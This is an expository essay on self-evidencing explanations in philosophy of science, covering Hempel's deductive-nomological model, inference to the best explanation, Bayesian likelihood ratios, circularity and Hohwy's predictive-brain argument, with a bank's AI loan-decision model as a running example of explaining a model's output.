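# Self-evidencing explanations and testability: when what is explained supports belief in the explanation

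## Explanations, evidence and model decisions: the basic terms

An explanation is self-evidencing when the fact it explains is also an essential part of the reason for believing it. Such explanations occur in physics, detective work and ordinary life, and lately in accounts of why an AI model gave one output rather than another. Because the fact seems to support its own explanation, one question is whether the reasoning is circular. Another is whether the explanation is testable, meaning that some possible observation would count against it.

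Someone crossing a field finds broad, latticed tracks in the snow and concludes that a person on snowshoes went by recently. The person on snowshoes explains the tracks, and unless somebody saw him, the tracks are the only reason to believe he was there.

Suppose a bank uses an AI model to decide on loan applications. The model's output for one applicant is a refusal, and the bank writes to tell her that her income was too low for the sum she wanted. If this is true, her low income explains the refusal. The refusal fits that explanation, but it would fit equally well with one based on her debts, her postcode or a clerk's typing error in her date of birth. How much reason the bank's statement gives her to believe the explanation depends on how the bank arrived at it.

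### The explanandum and the two why-questions

The standard vocabulary comes from *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, in which the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim (1948) divided an explanation into two parts. The explanandum is what needs explaining, and the explanans is the set of statements offered to account for it. Strictly, they used "explanandum" for the sentence that describes the phenomenon, but Hempel later used it for the phenomenon as well. In the snowshoe example, the explanandum is that there are tracks of a certain shape, and the explanans includes the statement that a person on snowshoes passed. In the bank example, the explanandum is that the model refused this application.

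An explanandum needs to be specific. Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, pointed out that a request to explain the northern lights has no clear meaning until someone specifies a fact about them, such as that they appear mostly at high latitudes. Often the request also contains an unstated contrast. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell but, as Lipton (2000) observed in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, it does not explain why the mercury rose rather than breaking the glass. The applicant may want to know why the model refused her rather than approving her, or why it refused her but approved her neighbour. If the neighbour earns the same and asked for the same sum, the applicant's income cannot explain the second contrast, though it may explain the first.

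Hempel distinguished two kinds of "why" question. Someone asking an explanation-seeking question accepts a fact and wants to know what brought it about. Someone asking a reason-seeking question, which he also called epistemic, wants grounds for believing that something is so, without assuming that it is. If a doctor says that a patient must have died of a heart attack, a colleague who asks why wants the evidence for the heart attack rather than its causes.

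A person can easily have a reason to believe that something is so without an explanation of why it is so. Lipton's *What Good Is an Explanation?* gives the example of an honest, expert computer adviser who tells a customer that his hard disc is badly fragmented. The customer now has an excellent reason to believe that the disc is fragmented but no idea why it is. Hempel did think that the two questions were connected in one direction, because an adequate answer to "why did it happen?" must also be a potential answer to "why believe that it happened?". For example, someone who knew that a person on snowshoes had crossed soft snow would have grounds to expect tracks, even before looking.

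In the snow example, "Why are there tracks?" is an explanation-seeking question, and the answer is that someone walked there. "Why believe that someone walked there?" is a reason-seeking question, and the answer is the tracks. The applicant's letter answers an explanation-seeking question, but her doubts are reason-seeking.

### The deductive-nomological model

Hempel and Oppenheim held that to explain an event is to deduce its description from general laws and statements of particular conditions. Hempel later called this pattern deductive-nomological, where "nomological" comes from the Greek word for law. In their first example, someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, and the mercury drops briefly and then rises fast. The particular conditions are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury and that it is now in hot water. The laws concern how glass and mercury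 expand with heat and how slowly glass conducts it. The glass warms first and expands, which gives the mercury more room, so its surface falls. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass, and the column rises. Anyone who knew these conditions and laws could have deduced both the drop and the rise.

In general form, with C for the conditions, L for the laws and E for the explanandum:

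C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ  
L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ  
therefore E

A sound explanation, on this account, meets four requirements:

1. The explanandum follows logically from the explanans.
2. The explanans contains general laws, and the deduction does not go through without them.
3. The explanans has empirical content, so that experiment or observation could test it, at least in principle.
4. The statements in the explanans are true.

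The third requirement is implicit in the first. If a set of statements entails an observable fact, it has at least one observable consequence, and so has some empirical content. This is easy to satisfy, because the consequence may be the explanandum itself, which was already known. Hempel and Oppenheim listed the requirement separately because some supposed explanations violate it. Their chief example is the attempt to explain living things by an "entelechy", or vital force. They objected that the vitalists had no indirect tests for statements about entelechies and no laws for how entelechies act. Invisibility alone was not the problem, since gravitational fields are invisible too, but physicists have indirect tests for statements about gravitational fields, and laws for how strong the fields are and how objects move in them.

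The fourth requirement is that the explanans be true, although nobody can guarantee truth. They considered requiring only good evidence for it and rejected the idea. Suppose that the evidence at one time strongly supports an explanans and later evidence counts heavily against it. If good support were enough, the explanation would have been correct for a while and then stopped being correct. But people ordinarily say that such an explanation was never correct, although there was once good reason to think it was.

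An explanation of this form could also have served as a prediction if someone had known the explanans beforehand. Hempel and Oppenheim used this to show how much everyday explanations leave out. Nobody could have predicted the accident from "The car turned over because a tyre blew out at high speed", since it contains no law and only some of the relevant conditions. The bank's letter similarly cites a condition, the low income, but leaves the reader to supply a generalisation, perhaps that this model rejects every application for more than five times the applicant's income.

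A generalisation can be true without explaining its instances. Hempel's example is "All members of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 are bald", which, even if true, does not explain why a particular member is bald. To distinguish laws from accidental generalisations like this one, he used a criterion from the philosopher Nelson Goodman: a law supports statements about what would have happened in other circumstances. The law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure supports the statement that this gas would have expanded if it had been heated that way. The generalisation about the board does not support the statement that another man would have been bald if he had been elected. Similarly, even if everyone the model refused last Tuesday was born in March, that would not explain the refusals. The generalisation behind the letter must also hold for applications nobody has submitted.

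The 1948 paper dealt only with laws that hold without exception; Hempel later added a second model for statistical laws. Philosophers still use the vocabulary of the deductive-nomological model, but they have found many problems with the theory itself. Lipton wrote that the model "has many flaws" and preferred a causal account, in which explaining something means giving information about its causes.

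### Potential and actual explanations

Hempel called an argument a potential explanation if it meets every requirement of the deductive-nomological model except that its explanans need not be true. For example, chemists once explained burning by the release of phlogiston, a substance that does not exist. Their account is still a potential explanation of some features of combustion. Outside the deductive model, the definition is looser. *Why it doesn’t matter whether the virtues are truth-conducive* (2014) counts any hypothesis that would explain a fact if it were true as a potential explanation of that fact. An actual explanation is a potential explanation whose explanans is true.

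Hempel distinguished both from how well supported an explanation is, which depends on how strongly a body of evidence supports its explanans. A potential explanation can therefore be true with hardly any support, if someone guessed well, or false despite strong support. The applicant has a potential explanation. Whether it is the actual one depends on what happened in the model, and how well supported it is depends on what she or the bank has found out.

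### Inference to the best explanation

People often conclude that a hypothesis is probably true because it would explain the evidence better than its available rivals would. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, or abduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of someone who comes into the kitchen in the morning, finds a plate, breadcrumbs, an open jar of jam and an empty milk carton, and concludes that a housemate had a midnight snack. A burglar might have stopped to eat, or a housemate might have arranged the scene as a hoax, but these explanations seem contrived by comparison.

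The conclusion of an inference to the best explanation does not follow logically from the evidence, and further evidence can overturn it. If two men who had ended their friendship in a terrible row are out jogging together, the best explanation seems to be that they have made up. If we then learn that they are former business partners with money matters still to settle, the inference may no longer be a good one, although every earlier premise is still true. Extra premises cannot undermine a deduction in this way.

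The textbook rule is to infer that the candidate explanation that best explains the evidence is true. Almost everyone who defends the inference qualifies this rule. Lipton noted that scientists sometimes accept none of the available explanations and sometimes accept several compatible ones, so he limited the choice to rival explanations available at the time and required the winner to be good enough in its own right. The word "available" has caused the most problems. Bas van Fraassen objected that the available hypotheses may all be false, in which case picking the best of them does not help. Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, sorts the replies into those that reformulate the inference and those that reject the objection.

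Lipton took "best" to mean the explanation that would provide the most understanding if it were correct, a quality he called "loveliness." He did so because a rule that defined "best" as most likely to be true would come close to advising people to believe what is likeliest, which gives them little help in finding it. He argued that scientists use loveliness as a guide to what is likely. An explanation can still be likely without being lovely. For example, the claim that opium makes people sleepy because it has a "dormative power" is very likely correct but provides almost no understanding.

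The snowshoe tracks example comes from a 2004 book by Lipton, who gave two rivals to the walker explanation, a trained monkey on snowshoes and an environmental artist etching the snow. *The Material Theory of Induction* seems right to object that nobody takes the monkey seriously, so the example makes the comparison with rivals look like a formality, whereas in real science the rivals are serious and beating them can take decades. The loan case is closer to the scientific ones because debts and postcodes are both ordinary candidates for the explanation.

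Even the applicant's trust in the letter may rest on an inference of this kind. Several philosophers hold that people are justified in believing testimony because the best explanation for why someone says something is normally that they believe it and formed that belief responsibly.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

None of this puts a number on how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis. Bayes' rule does, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds on a hypothesis H are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The rule gives the odds after some evidence E has come in (the posterior odds) from the odds before (the prior odds):

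posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The vertical bar means "given". The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Dividing Bayes' theorem for H, P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E), by the same theorem for not-H gives the rule. The division cancels P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, which is usually the hardest quantity to estimate.

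MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Updating* (2022) works through a test with these numbers. The prior probability of the hypothesis is 0.005, say that a person has some uncommon condition. The test comes out positive in 99% of cases where the hypothesis is true and in 2% of cases where it is false. Then:

prior odds = 0.005 / 0.995, or 1 to 199  
likelihood ratio = 0.99 / 0.02 = 49.5  
posterior odds = 49.5 / 199, or about 1 to 4

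The probability is the first number in the odds divided by the sum of both, so odds of 1 to 4 are a probability of 1/5, or 20%. The positive result has multiplied the odds by about fifty, but the hypothesis is still more likely false than true because its odds were so low beforehand.

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The rule also works for two specific rival hypotheses, with the second replacing not-H, and *Introduction to Bayes' rule* gives it in that form. If a refusal is about as probable on the hypothesis that the model refuses applicants with low incomes as on the hypothesis that it refuses applicants with high debts, the refusal barely changes the odds between them.

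### What a model decision is

A model, such as one a bank uses to decide on loans, is a program that turns numbers describing an input into an output by a fixed series of calculations, and a model decision is one output for one input. The calculations use stored numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure has adjusted until the outputs matched the recorded results of past cases reasonably well. The bank can still inspect the model, whereas the walker is gone by the time anyone finds the tracks, but the reason for a refusal may still have to be inferred because nobody wrote reasons into the parameters. Take a toy model with three parameters that computes 2 × income − 3 × debt + 1 × years in the present job, with income and debt in tens of thousands, and refuses the loan when the total is negative. An applicant with an income of 4, a debt of 3 and a job that she started this week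 gets 8 − 9 + 0 = −1. The calculation entails the refusal, as a deductive-nomological explanation should, but it does not single out one reason as the letter did. The reason could be her income, her debt or her new job, since one more unit of income, one less unit of debt or one more year in the job would each have brought an approval. Each parameter in the toy model at least applies to something with a name, but a large neural network may have billions of parameters, and a single one usually does not correspond to anything as recognisable as debt. Researchers have therefore had to develop separate methods for explaining what such a model does.

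## Self-evidencing explanations and the charge of circularity

Hempel introduced the term "self-evidencing" in 1965 while defending the claim that any adequate explanation could have served as a prediction. Critics pointed to explanations that nobody could have known until the event had happened. Hempel accepted these explanations as legitimate, called them self-evidencing and argued that they need not be circular.

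### The dispute over prediction

Hempel's claim was half of a larger thesis, that explanation and prediction have the same structure. He thought the other half, that every adequate prediction could also serve as an explanation, was open to question. For example, small whitish spots inside the cheeks are an early symptom of measles, so a doctor who sees them can predict a fever, but few people would say that the spots explain the fever.

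The half he defended follows from the link he saw between the two why-questions. If an explanation must also give grounds for believing that the event happened, then someone who had the explanation beforehand could have expected the event, either with certainty or at least with reasonable probability.

Michael Scriven objected with the case of paresis, a form of partial paralysis. Only syphilis causes it, but few people with syphilis develop it. Scriven argued that a patient's earlier syphilis explains his paresis, even though a doctor who knew about the syphilis should have predicted that he would not get paresis. Hempel replied that the syphilis alone does not explain the paresis, just as buying a ticket does not explain why someone won the Irish sweepstakes, even though only people who have bought a ticket can win.

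The philosopher Stephen Toulmin observed that many scientists credit Darwin's theory with great explanatory power, although none has used it to predict the emergence of a new species. Hempel thought people overestimate how much the theory explains by itself. To explain why the dinosaurs died out, a biologist would need many further hypotheses about their environment and competitors. With enough of these, the biologist could also have given the extinction some probability in advance.

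Another of Scriven's objections led Hempel to self-evidencing explanations. In his example, a man kills his wife, whom he knew to have been unfaithful, and people explain the killing by his intense jealousy. They may have known beforehand that he was jealous, but only the killing showed them that his jealousy was intense enough to make him kill. Scriven also described a bridge that collapses from metal fatigue. Investigators might reason that only an excessive load, external damage or metal fatigue could have caused the collapse, rule out the first two, and find signs of fatigue. But their evidence that the fatigue was bad enough to cause a collapse includes the collapse itself.

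Hempel agreed with Scriven about the evidence in these cases but denied that they refuted his claim. The claim was conditional, stating that if someone had known everything in the explanans beforehand, they could have predicted the event. Nobody in Scriven's cases had that knowledge, so the cases do not contradict it. Hempel added that neither logic nor the laws of nature make such knowledge impossible, and that the obstacle is practical and may be temporary.

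This reply is convincing for the bridge, because engineers can look for cracks in metal before anything collapses, but it is less convincing for the husband. If "intense enough to make him kill" describes a state that a psychologist could in principle have detected earlier, Hempel is right. If it only means that the man was going to kill, it describes no separate state to detect, and the explanans repeats the explanandum.

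The bank's letter to the loan applicant has a similar gap. Her payslips are independent evidence of what she earns, but the refusal may be the bank's only evidence that her income was low enough for this model to refuse her.

### Hempel's definition

Hempel calls an explanation self-evidencing if the information that the explanandum is true is "an indispensable part of the only available evidential support" for at least one of the statements in the explanans. The remaining statements may be well supported by other evidence.

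His main example is the dark lines at certain wavelengths in the light from a star. The explanation is that the star's atmosphere contains elements such as hydrogen, helium and calcium, whose atoms absorb light at those wavelengths. The explanans also includes optical theory and the assumption that the spectroscope works, both of which physicists can test without looking at this star. However, the dark lines may be the only evidence that this star has hydrogen in its atmosphere.

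The lines are only part of that evidence, because they support the hypothesis about hydrogen only together with the background theory that connects the element with the lines. Someone who knew no optics could not infer the presence of hydrogen from them. This is why the definition requires only that the explanandum be an indispensable part of the evidence.

The word "available" makes the definition relative to a time. Hempel counted only the evidence that exists when someone presents the explanation, so an explanation can stop being self-evidencing without changing at all. He illustrated this with skin cancer. Strong ultraviolet radiation causes skin cancer in some people but not in others, and he called the people in whom it does so radiation-sensitive. A doctor explains a patient's cancer as follows:

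The patient was exposed to strong radiation.  
The patient is radiation-sensitive.  
Radiation-sensitive people develop skin cancer when exposed to strong radiation.  
Therefore the patient developed skin cancer.

The doctor has separate evidence of the exposure, but the only evidence that the patient is radiation-sensitive is that the exposure led to cancer. If researchers found another test for sensitivity, the doctor could establish the second line before any cancer appeared, and the same four lines would serve as a prediction. Hempel thought this also helped with the puzzle about paresis. When people accept that syphilis explains a patient's paresis, they may tacitly add that the patient was one of the susceptible few, which they know only from the paresis.

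A self-evidencing explanation can have very weak support. In Karl Popper's example, someone explains a rough sea by Neptune's anger and offers the rough sea as the evidence that Neptune is angry. The demand for independent tests is a response to this kind of explanation. But Hempel denied that the support has to be weak. In the case of the star, established theory may indicate that those dark lines occur *only if* the elements are present. Such a theory, together with the lines, implies that the star has hydrogen. If the theory instead allowed that other things might produce the lines too, the lines would not settle whether the star has hydrogen.

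### The receding galaxy and the snowshoe tracks

The example that Lipton used most was a galaxy that is moving away from the earth. Each chemical element emits and absorbs light at wavelengths that physicists have measured in the laboratory. When the source of the light is receding, the whole pattern reaches the observer at longer wavelengths, which for visible light means nearer the red end of the spectrum. At speeds far below that of light, the size of this red shift gives the speed:

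(observed wavelength − laboratory wavelength) / laboratory wavelength ≈ speed of recession / speed of light

Suppose a line of hydrogen has a wavelength of 656.3 nanometres in the laboratory and 662.9 nanometres in the light from a galaxy. The difference of 6.6 nanometres is about 1% of the laboratory wavelength, so the galaxy is receding at about 1% of the speed of light, or 3,000 kilometres per second.

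An astronomer can use this equation in both directions. From the galaxy's speed, she can deduce where the hydrogen line should appear, and this deduction explains the red shift. From the line's position, she can calculate the speed, which is how she knows it. But as Lipton pointed out, the recession explains the red shift, while the red shift does not explain the recession, even if it is essential evidence for it.

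The astronomer calculated the speed from the red shift, so the two were bound to fit. If the shift had been twice as large, she would have calculated about twice the speed. The fit therefore does not show that motion shifted the light, and she needs other grounds for believing that. *Possible Interpretations of Red-Shifts*, from a time when astronomers still called galaxies nebulae, gives some. The other known ways of producing a red shift would also produce conspicuous effects that astronomers do not find. The paper leaves open the possibility that red shifts come from an unrecognised principle of nature. The evidence for the recession therefore consists of the optical theory, the absence of those other effects and the red shift itself, which the astronomer cannot do without.

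The snowshoe tracks example works the same way without the arithmetic, with the finder's knowledge of the prints that snowshoes leave taking the place of the optical theory. If a neighbour then says he saw a woman on snowshoes there at eight o'clock, the explanation of the tracks is still that a person on snowshoes went by. But it is no longer self-evidencing in Hempel's sense, because the finder now has a reason besides the tracks to believe that someone did.

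Self-evidencing explanations are common. Lipton suggested that one reason is that people often infer a hypothesis precisely because it would explain what they have found. In another of his examples, he finds a disembowelled teddy bear on the living-room floor and infers that Rex has misbehaved again.

Lipton therefore saw inference to the best explanation as an extension of the idea of self-evidencing explanations. On what he called the natural view, a scientist first decides which hypotheses to accept and later, when asked for an explanation, picks one from those already accepted. Inference to the best explanation partly reverses this order, since the scientist has to ask how well a hypothesis would explain the evidence before deciding whether to accept it. This claim is stronger than Hempel's. Hempel required only that the explanandum be indispensable evidence for part of the explanans,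 not that it be evidence *because* the explanans would explain it.

### Self-evident propositions and circular explanations

"Self-evidencing" and "self-evident" mean nearly opposite things. A proposition is self-evident if anyone who understands it can see that it is true without making any observations, as with "a whole is at least as large as any of its parts". Nobody could discover by reflection that a person on snowshoes crossed the field this morning. That hypothesis needs evidence as much as any other, and the evidence is the fact that it explains.

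A self-evidencing explanation is also different from a circular one, in which the explanans contains the explanandum. "There are tracks in the field because something left tracks there" is circular, or close to it. "There are tracks in the field because a person on snowshoes crossed it" is not circular, since its explanans does not mention tracks and could have been true without them, for instance if the snow had frozen too hard to take a print. According to Hempel, the information that the event occurred is evidence for one of the premises of a self-evidencing explanation but is not itself a premise, so the event does not explain itself.

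### Whether all good explanations are self-evidencing

Lipton said only that good explanations may be self-evidencing, and many are. The bolder statement that good explanations *are* self-evidencing can suggest that this is part of what makes them good. That statement has a strong reading and a weak one.

The strong reading, on which every good explanation is self-evidencing in Hempel's sense, is false. An explanation is self-evidencing in this sense if, without the explanandum, there would not be enough evidence for the explanans. Suppose a woman watching cricket from her garden sees the batsman hit the ball through her neighbour's window. The ball explains the broken window very well, but she saw the ball before it reached the glass and would have believed in it just as firmly if it had missed.

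Scriven's point about the jealous husband complicates this example. The explanans must include not only the ball but also a claim that a ball this hard, at this speed, is enough to break a pane like that one. If she knew this only because the pane broke, the explanation would be self-evidencing after all. With a cricket ball and ordinary window glass, she knew it already and could have predicted the break. If it had been a tennis ball, she might have expected it to bounce off. If the pane had broken anyway, she might have concluded that it was already cracked, with the break as her only evidence for the crack. A convenient test is therefore whether she could have predicted the break from what she knew beforehand. If she could, her explanation is not self-evidencing in the strong sense.

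On the weak reading, the explanandum adds some support to every good explanation, even one that already has enough. For example, a woman who wondered whether she had really seen a ball would be a little surer after hearing the window break. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy, in *The self-evidencing brain* (2016), credits Hempel with noticing that all explanations are self-evidencing to some degree. But Hempel only mentioned this as a view that somebody might hold about deductive-nomological explanations. He called the additional support slight and decided not to use "self-evidencing" so broadly.

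The weak reading is much more plausible, but it does not distinguish good explanations from bad ones. A trained monkey on snowshoes would also have left tracks, so the tracks make that explanation more probable, though still extremely improbable. How much support the explanandum adds depends on how likely it would have been if the explanation were false. Whether an explanation is self-evidencing in the strong sense depends on where its evidence comes from, and is neither a merit nor a fault.

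### The charge of circularity

Even if nothing is wrong with an explanation such as that of the tracks, the reasoning behind it can look circular. The finder believes in the walker because of the tracks, and then says that the tracks are there because of the walker. With H for the hypothesis and E for the explanandum, the charge is:

1. H explains E, so E rests on H.
2. E is the evidence for H, so H rests on E.
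3. Therefore H rests on itself.

The argument seems valid only because "rests on" has a different meaning in each premise. In the first premise, it refers to what caused the tracks, which would not be there if nobody had walked across the field. In the second, it refers to the finder's reasons, since she would not believe in the walker if she did not believe in the tracks. The critic's charge of circularity would hold only if she also believed in the tracks because she believed in the walker, but she believes in them because she looked at the snow.

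Neither relation is circular when we follow it separately. The tracks are there because a woman walked across the field, and she walked across it because, say, she was visiting a friend. The finder's eyesight had no role in making them. The finder believes that somebody walked there because she believes that there are tracks, and she believes that because she can see them. Her reasons don't include the woman's visit to her friend.

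*Reasons* (2014) reports that most writers on explanation and justification try to distinguish the two with an example that succeeds as one and fails as the other. In the walker example, "Somebody on snowshoes went by" is a good explanation of the tracks but gives the finder no additional reason to believe the tracks are there. In the computer adviser example, the customer had a reason but no explanation.

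Even so, *Resisting Explanation* describes argument and explanation as linked, with each using what the other produces. The finder argues from the tracks to the walker and uses the walker to explain the tracks. She may then wonder why anyone would cross the field so early and look for more evidence. This is harmless as long as she does not count the explanation as further evidence for the tracks.

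The charge of circularity does succeed against one theory of explanation. Some philosophers have thought that understanding why something happened means having a good reason to believe that it happened, and that an explanation supplies this reason. If so, the walker could explain the tracks only by being a reason to believe in them, which would be circular because the tracks are the reason to believe in the walker. Lipton concluded that the theory must be wrong, since it would rule out many good explanations. He thought the theory that explaining something means making it familiar had a related problem, because it would be odd for a surprising fact to provide essential evidence for a familiar one. He found no such difficulty in the theories that explaining something means giving its causes, fitting it into a larger pattern or showing that it had to happen. For example, a cause can explain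 its effect even if we know about the cause only through the effect.

Lipton associated the theory about reasons with Hempel, who did insist that an adequate explanation provides grounds for believing that the event occurred. But Hempel also wrote that this is not the purpose of an explanation, because the person who asks "why?" already accepts that the event occurred. He claimed only that the explanans *would* provide grounds if someone had properly established it. This makes his position consistent, but it means the finder of the tracks has no use for those grounds. She must have gained something else from the explanation, and the obvious candidate is information about the cause.

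### When the circle is vicious

The defence against the charge works only if the finder has grounds for E that do not come from H. If someone challenges E and she answers with H, she loses this defence. Hempel acknowledged that a self-evidencing explanation would be open to the charge of circularity if somebody offered it as proof that the event occurred.

Suppose a colleague tells the astronomer that her spectrograph may be badly calibrated, in which case there is no red shift. She cannot reply that there must be one because the galaxy is receding at 3,000 kilometres per second. Her only reason for believing in the recession is the measurement he has just questioned. She can, however, point the instrument at a lamp whose wavelengths she knows and check whether it reads them correctly.

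Hohwy described a similar case in which someone finds a footprint in the snow outside a window and comes to believe that a burglar is about, because that seems to be the best explanation. Someone else then suggests that hoaxers made the print to trick people into believing in burglars. The finder's belief may have been well justified until then, but she cannot use it to dismiss the hoaxers. If she says that there was no hoax because there was a burglar, and that she knows there was a burglar because of the footprint, she has assumed what the other person doubts.

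Hohwy presented the suggestion of a hoax as a doubt about whether the evidence occurred, but whether it is one depends on how we describe the evidence. If E is that a foot left a print in the snow, and the hoaxers used a carved block of wood, then E is false. If E is that there is a foot-shaped hollow in the snow, then E is true on both accounts, and the hoax is a rival explanation of it. The burglar hypothesis, H, cannot help rule out the hoax in either case. If the doubt is about whether E occurred, H cannot settle it because the support for H comes from E. If we are choosing between rival explanations, the hollow already supports H as much as it can, and citing H against the hoax would count the hollow twice.

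The finder has some legitimate replies. She can look for other evidence, such as a forced lock or a second set of prints leading to a van full of students. She can also appeal to what she knew before she saw the footprint, for example that there have been several burglaries in her street this winter and that she has never heard of anyone faking one. This makes a burglar more likely than a hoax without relying on the footprint. She would be arguing in a circle only if she used the extra confidence in burglars that the footprint itself gave her.

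### Hohwy's extension to perception

Hohwy called the arrangement in which H explains E and E is evidence for H an explanatory-evidentiary circle. He argued that the brain is always in such a circle, given a theory from neuroscience that he assumed for the sake of argument. According to this theory, all the brain does is reduce the difference between the sensory input it predicts and the input it receives. It can revise its model of the world to improve the predictions, or move the body so that the input matches them. On this theory, seeing a cup means that a model with a cup in it currently predicts the input from the eyes better than other models do.

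Hohwy treated this process as inference to the best explanation in Bayesian form. The model explains the sensory input, and the sensory input is the evidence for the model. This circularity is no worse than in the footprint case until a sceptic suggests that an evil scientist is producing all of the sensory input. The woman with the footprint could check the lock, but if she doubts her sensory input as a whole, whatever she checks will reach her as more sensory input. Independent evidence, as Hohwy put it, would require us to crawl outside our own brains. He concluded that we cannot exclude the evil scientist, that the Bayesian framework entails scepticism, and that anybody who rejects scepticism must also reject the theory.

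The first part of this conclusion seems right, although it depends little on the theory of prediction. As Hohwy acknowledged, the same familiar point arises for older theories on which perception is a computation over sensory input. It is less clear that Bayesian reasoning leads to scepticism in any stronger sense. If the input would be the same with a scientist as with an ordinary world, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the input does not change the odds. Someone who started with very long odds against the scientist cannot cite her senses as a reason for those odds, but Bayes' rule does not require her to shorten them.

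The philosopher Andy Clark accepts much of the same theory of the brain but not this picture of the mind. In a passage that Hohwy quotes, Clark wrote that we perceive the world itself, not an internal hypothesis about it. He thought that prediction and inference put the brain in touch with the world and introduce "no worrisome barrier between mind and world". Hohwy answered that inference always leaves a gap between a model and its causes, just as having samples of rain and their average differs from having access to the rainfall. Faster processing or more layers of it would not close the gap.

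Clark and Hohwy seem to be partly answering different questions. Clark's claim is about what we perceive when perception goes well. A person can perceive a cup through inference, just as she can see a bird through binoculars, even if she cannot prove to a sceptic that the binoculars are not a screen. This is a good reply to the suggestion that we perceive only our own hypotheses. But it does not provide the independent evidence the sceptic asks for, so it does not answer Hohwy's point about the scientist.

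Much of the later dispute has been about where the mind's boundary lies. Hohwy took the boundary around the brain's evidence to be the mind's boundary too, which would leave the body and its surroundings outside the mind. Clark, in a later reply, *Busting out*, argues that a predictive brain does not imply a mind that stops at the skull, and that such brains can be parts of larger cognitive circuits. Fabry, in *Transcending the evidentiary boundary*, challenges Hohwy's argument from analogy for this boundary. Anderson, in *Of Bayes and Bullets*, attributes the problem to Hohwy's model of perception and thinks other models can keep the prediction without cutting the mind off from the world.

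In his later book *The self-evidencing agent*, Hohwy kept the idea of what he calls "profound epistemic solitude" but combined it with modest optimism that the world allows us to get things right. He also responded to the worry that self-evidencing is perniciously circular, arguing that it is compatible with accurate beliefs. His use of the term differs from Hempel's. For Hempel, an explanation was self-evidencing because of the evidence someone had for it at the time, and talking to a neighbour could change that. Hohwy applies the term to living agents, whom he identifies with models of the world that exist because they explain what they observe. On his account, an agent must be self-evidencing to exist at all, so no further evidence could stop it from being so.

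## How much an explained fact supports its explanation

Even when a self-evidencing explanation is not circular, the fact it explains may support it strongly, weakly or not at all. The strength of this support depends on how much less likely the fact would have been if the explanation were false. A good fit with the fact is not enough, because a false explanation can fit just as well.

### The likelihood ratio and fit

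Suppose that before the finder reached the field, she thought there was a 10% chance that someone on snowshoes had crossed it that morning. If someone had, she would expect tracks with a probability of 0.8, since fresh snow might have covered them. If nobody had, she would give tracks of that shape one chance in a thousand, to allow for monkeys, artists and anything else. By Bayes' rule:

prior odds = 0.10 / 0.90, or 1 to 9  
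likelihood ratio = 0.8 / 0.001 = 800  
posterior odds = 800 to 9, or about 89 to 1

The probability that someone walked there has risen from 0.10 to about 0.99.

Now take a commuter whose bus is late and who wonders whether the driver overslept. Nobody else can drive the bus, so if he overslept, it was bound to be late. She thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance of this. But the bus is late on nine mornings in ten even when the driver gets up on time:

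prior odds = 0.10 / 0.90, or 1 to 9  
likelihood ratio = 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11  
posterior odds = 10 to 81

That is a probability of about 0.11. The oversleeping fits its fact better than the walker does, because it entails that the bus would be late, whereas the walker only made tracks likely. But the late bus raised the probability of the oversleeping by one percentage point, while the tracks raised the probability of the walker by 89.

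In the snow example, the smaller likelihood does most of the work. If the walker had made tracks only 40% likely instead of 80%, the posterior probability would still be about 0.98. But if tracks turned up on one morning in ten without a walker, it would fall to 0.47. This smaller likelihood is an average over all the ways in which the explanation could be false, here called R₁, R₂ and so on:

P(E | not-H) = P(E | R₁) × P(R₁ | not-H) + P(E | R₂) × P(R₂ | not-H) + …

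A monkey on snowshoes would almost certainly have left tracks, so its first factor is close to 1. But it adds almost nothing to the sum because its second factor is tiny.

When an explanation entails the fact it explains, as every deductive-nomological explanation does, Bayes' theorem reduces to P(H | E) = P(H) / P(E). The amount of support then depends only on how improbable the fact was overall. The commuter's probability that the bus would be late was 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91, so a late bus makes any hypothesis that entails it only about 1.1 times as probable as it was.

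A fact can even count against a hypothesis that would explain it. If a punctual colleague sometimes steps in for a driver who oversleeps, so that the bus is late on only 80% of those mornings, the late bus lowers the probability that the driver overslept to about 0.09.

On the weak reading of "good explanations are self-evidencing", the explanandum adds some support to every good explanation. This is therefore true only where the fact would be less expected if the explanation were false. Some correct explanations don't meet this condition. Suppose a guest switches off the hall light just before midnight, when a timer would have switched it off anyway. At ten past twelve, the hall is dark because the guest switched off the light. But someone who knows about the timer would expect a dark hall with or without her, so the darkness gives them no reason to believe that she was there.

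### Evidence that is already known

The finder had assigned a probability to the walker before she saw the tracks. Often, though, people know a fact long before anyone thinks of the explanation. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that the fact then seems to give the explanation no support under Bayes' rule. If someone is already certain of E, her probability for E is 1 whether she assumes H is true or false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and her odds on H do not change.

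His example was the orbit of Mercury. The planet's closest point to the sun shifts slightly with each orbit, and Newton's theory could not account for about 43 arcseconds of this shift per century, roughly a hundredth of a degree. Astronomers had known about the discrepancy for over half a century when Einstein calculated in 1915 that his general theory of relativity accounts for it. Physicists regard this as strong evidence for the theory, but on the simple Bayesian account it was no evidence. The problem affects every self-evidencing explanation, because anyone who asks for an explanation already accepts the fact to be explained.

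One answer is to use the probabilities a person would have if she did not know E. The snow calculation does this. A finder standing in front of the tracks has no doubt about them, but she can still judge how surprising they would have been on a morning when nobody crossed the field. This answer is harder to apply to Mercury, because nobody had an opinion about general relativity before learning of the discrepancy, and it is unclear what physicists would have believed about gravity if they had never found it.

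Daniel Garber gave a different answer in 1983. Einstein learned in 1915 that his theory entails the shift, and this discovery could raise his confidence in the theory even though he already knew about the shift. Standard Bayesian theory cannot represent such a discovery because it assumes that people know all the logical consequences of their beliefs. Garber tried to do without that assumption.

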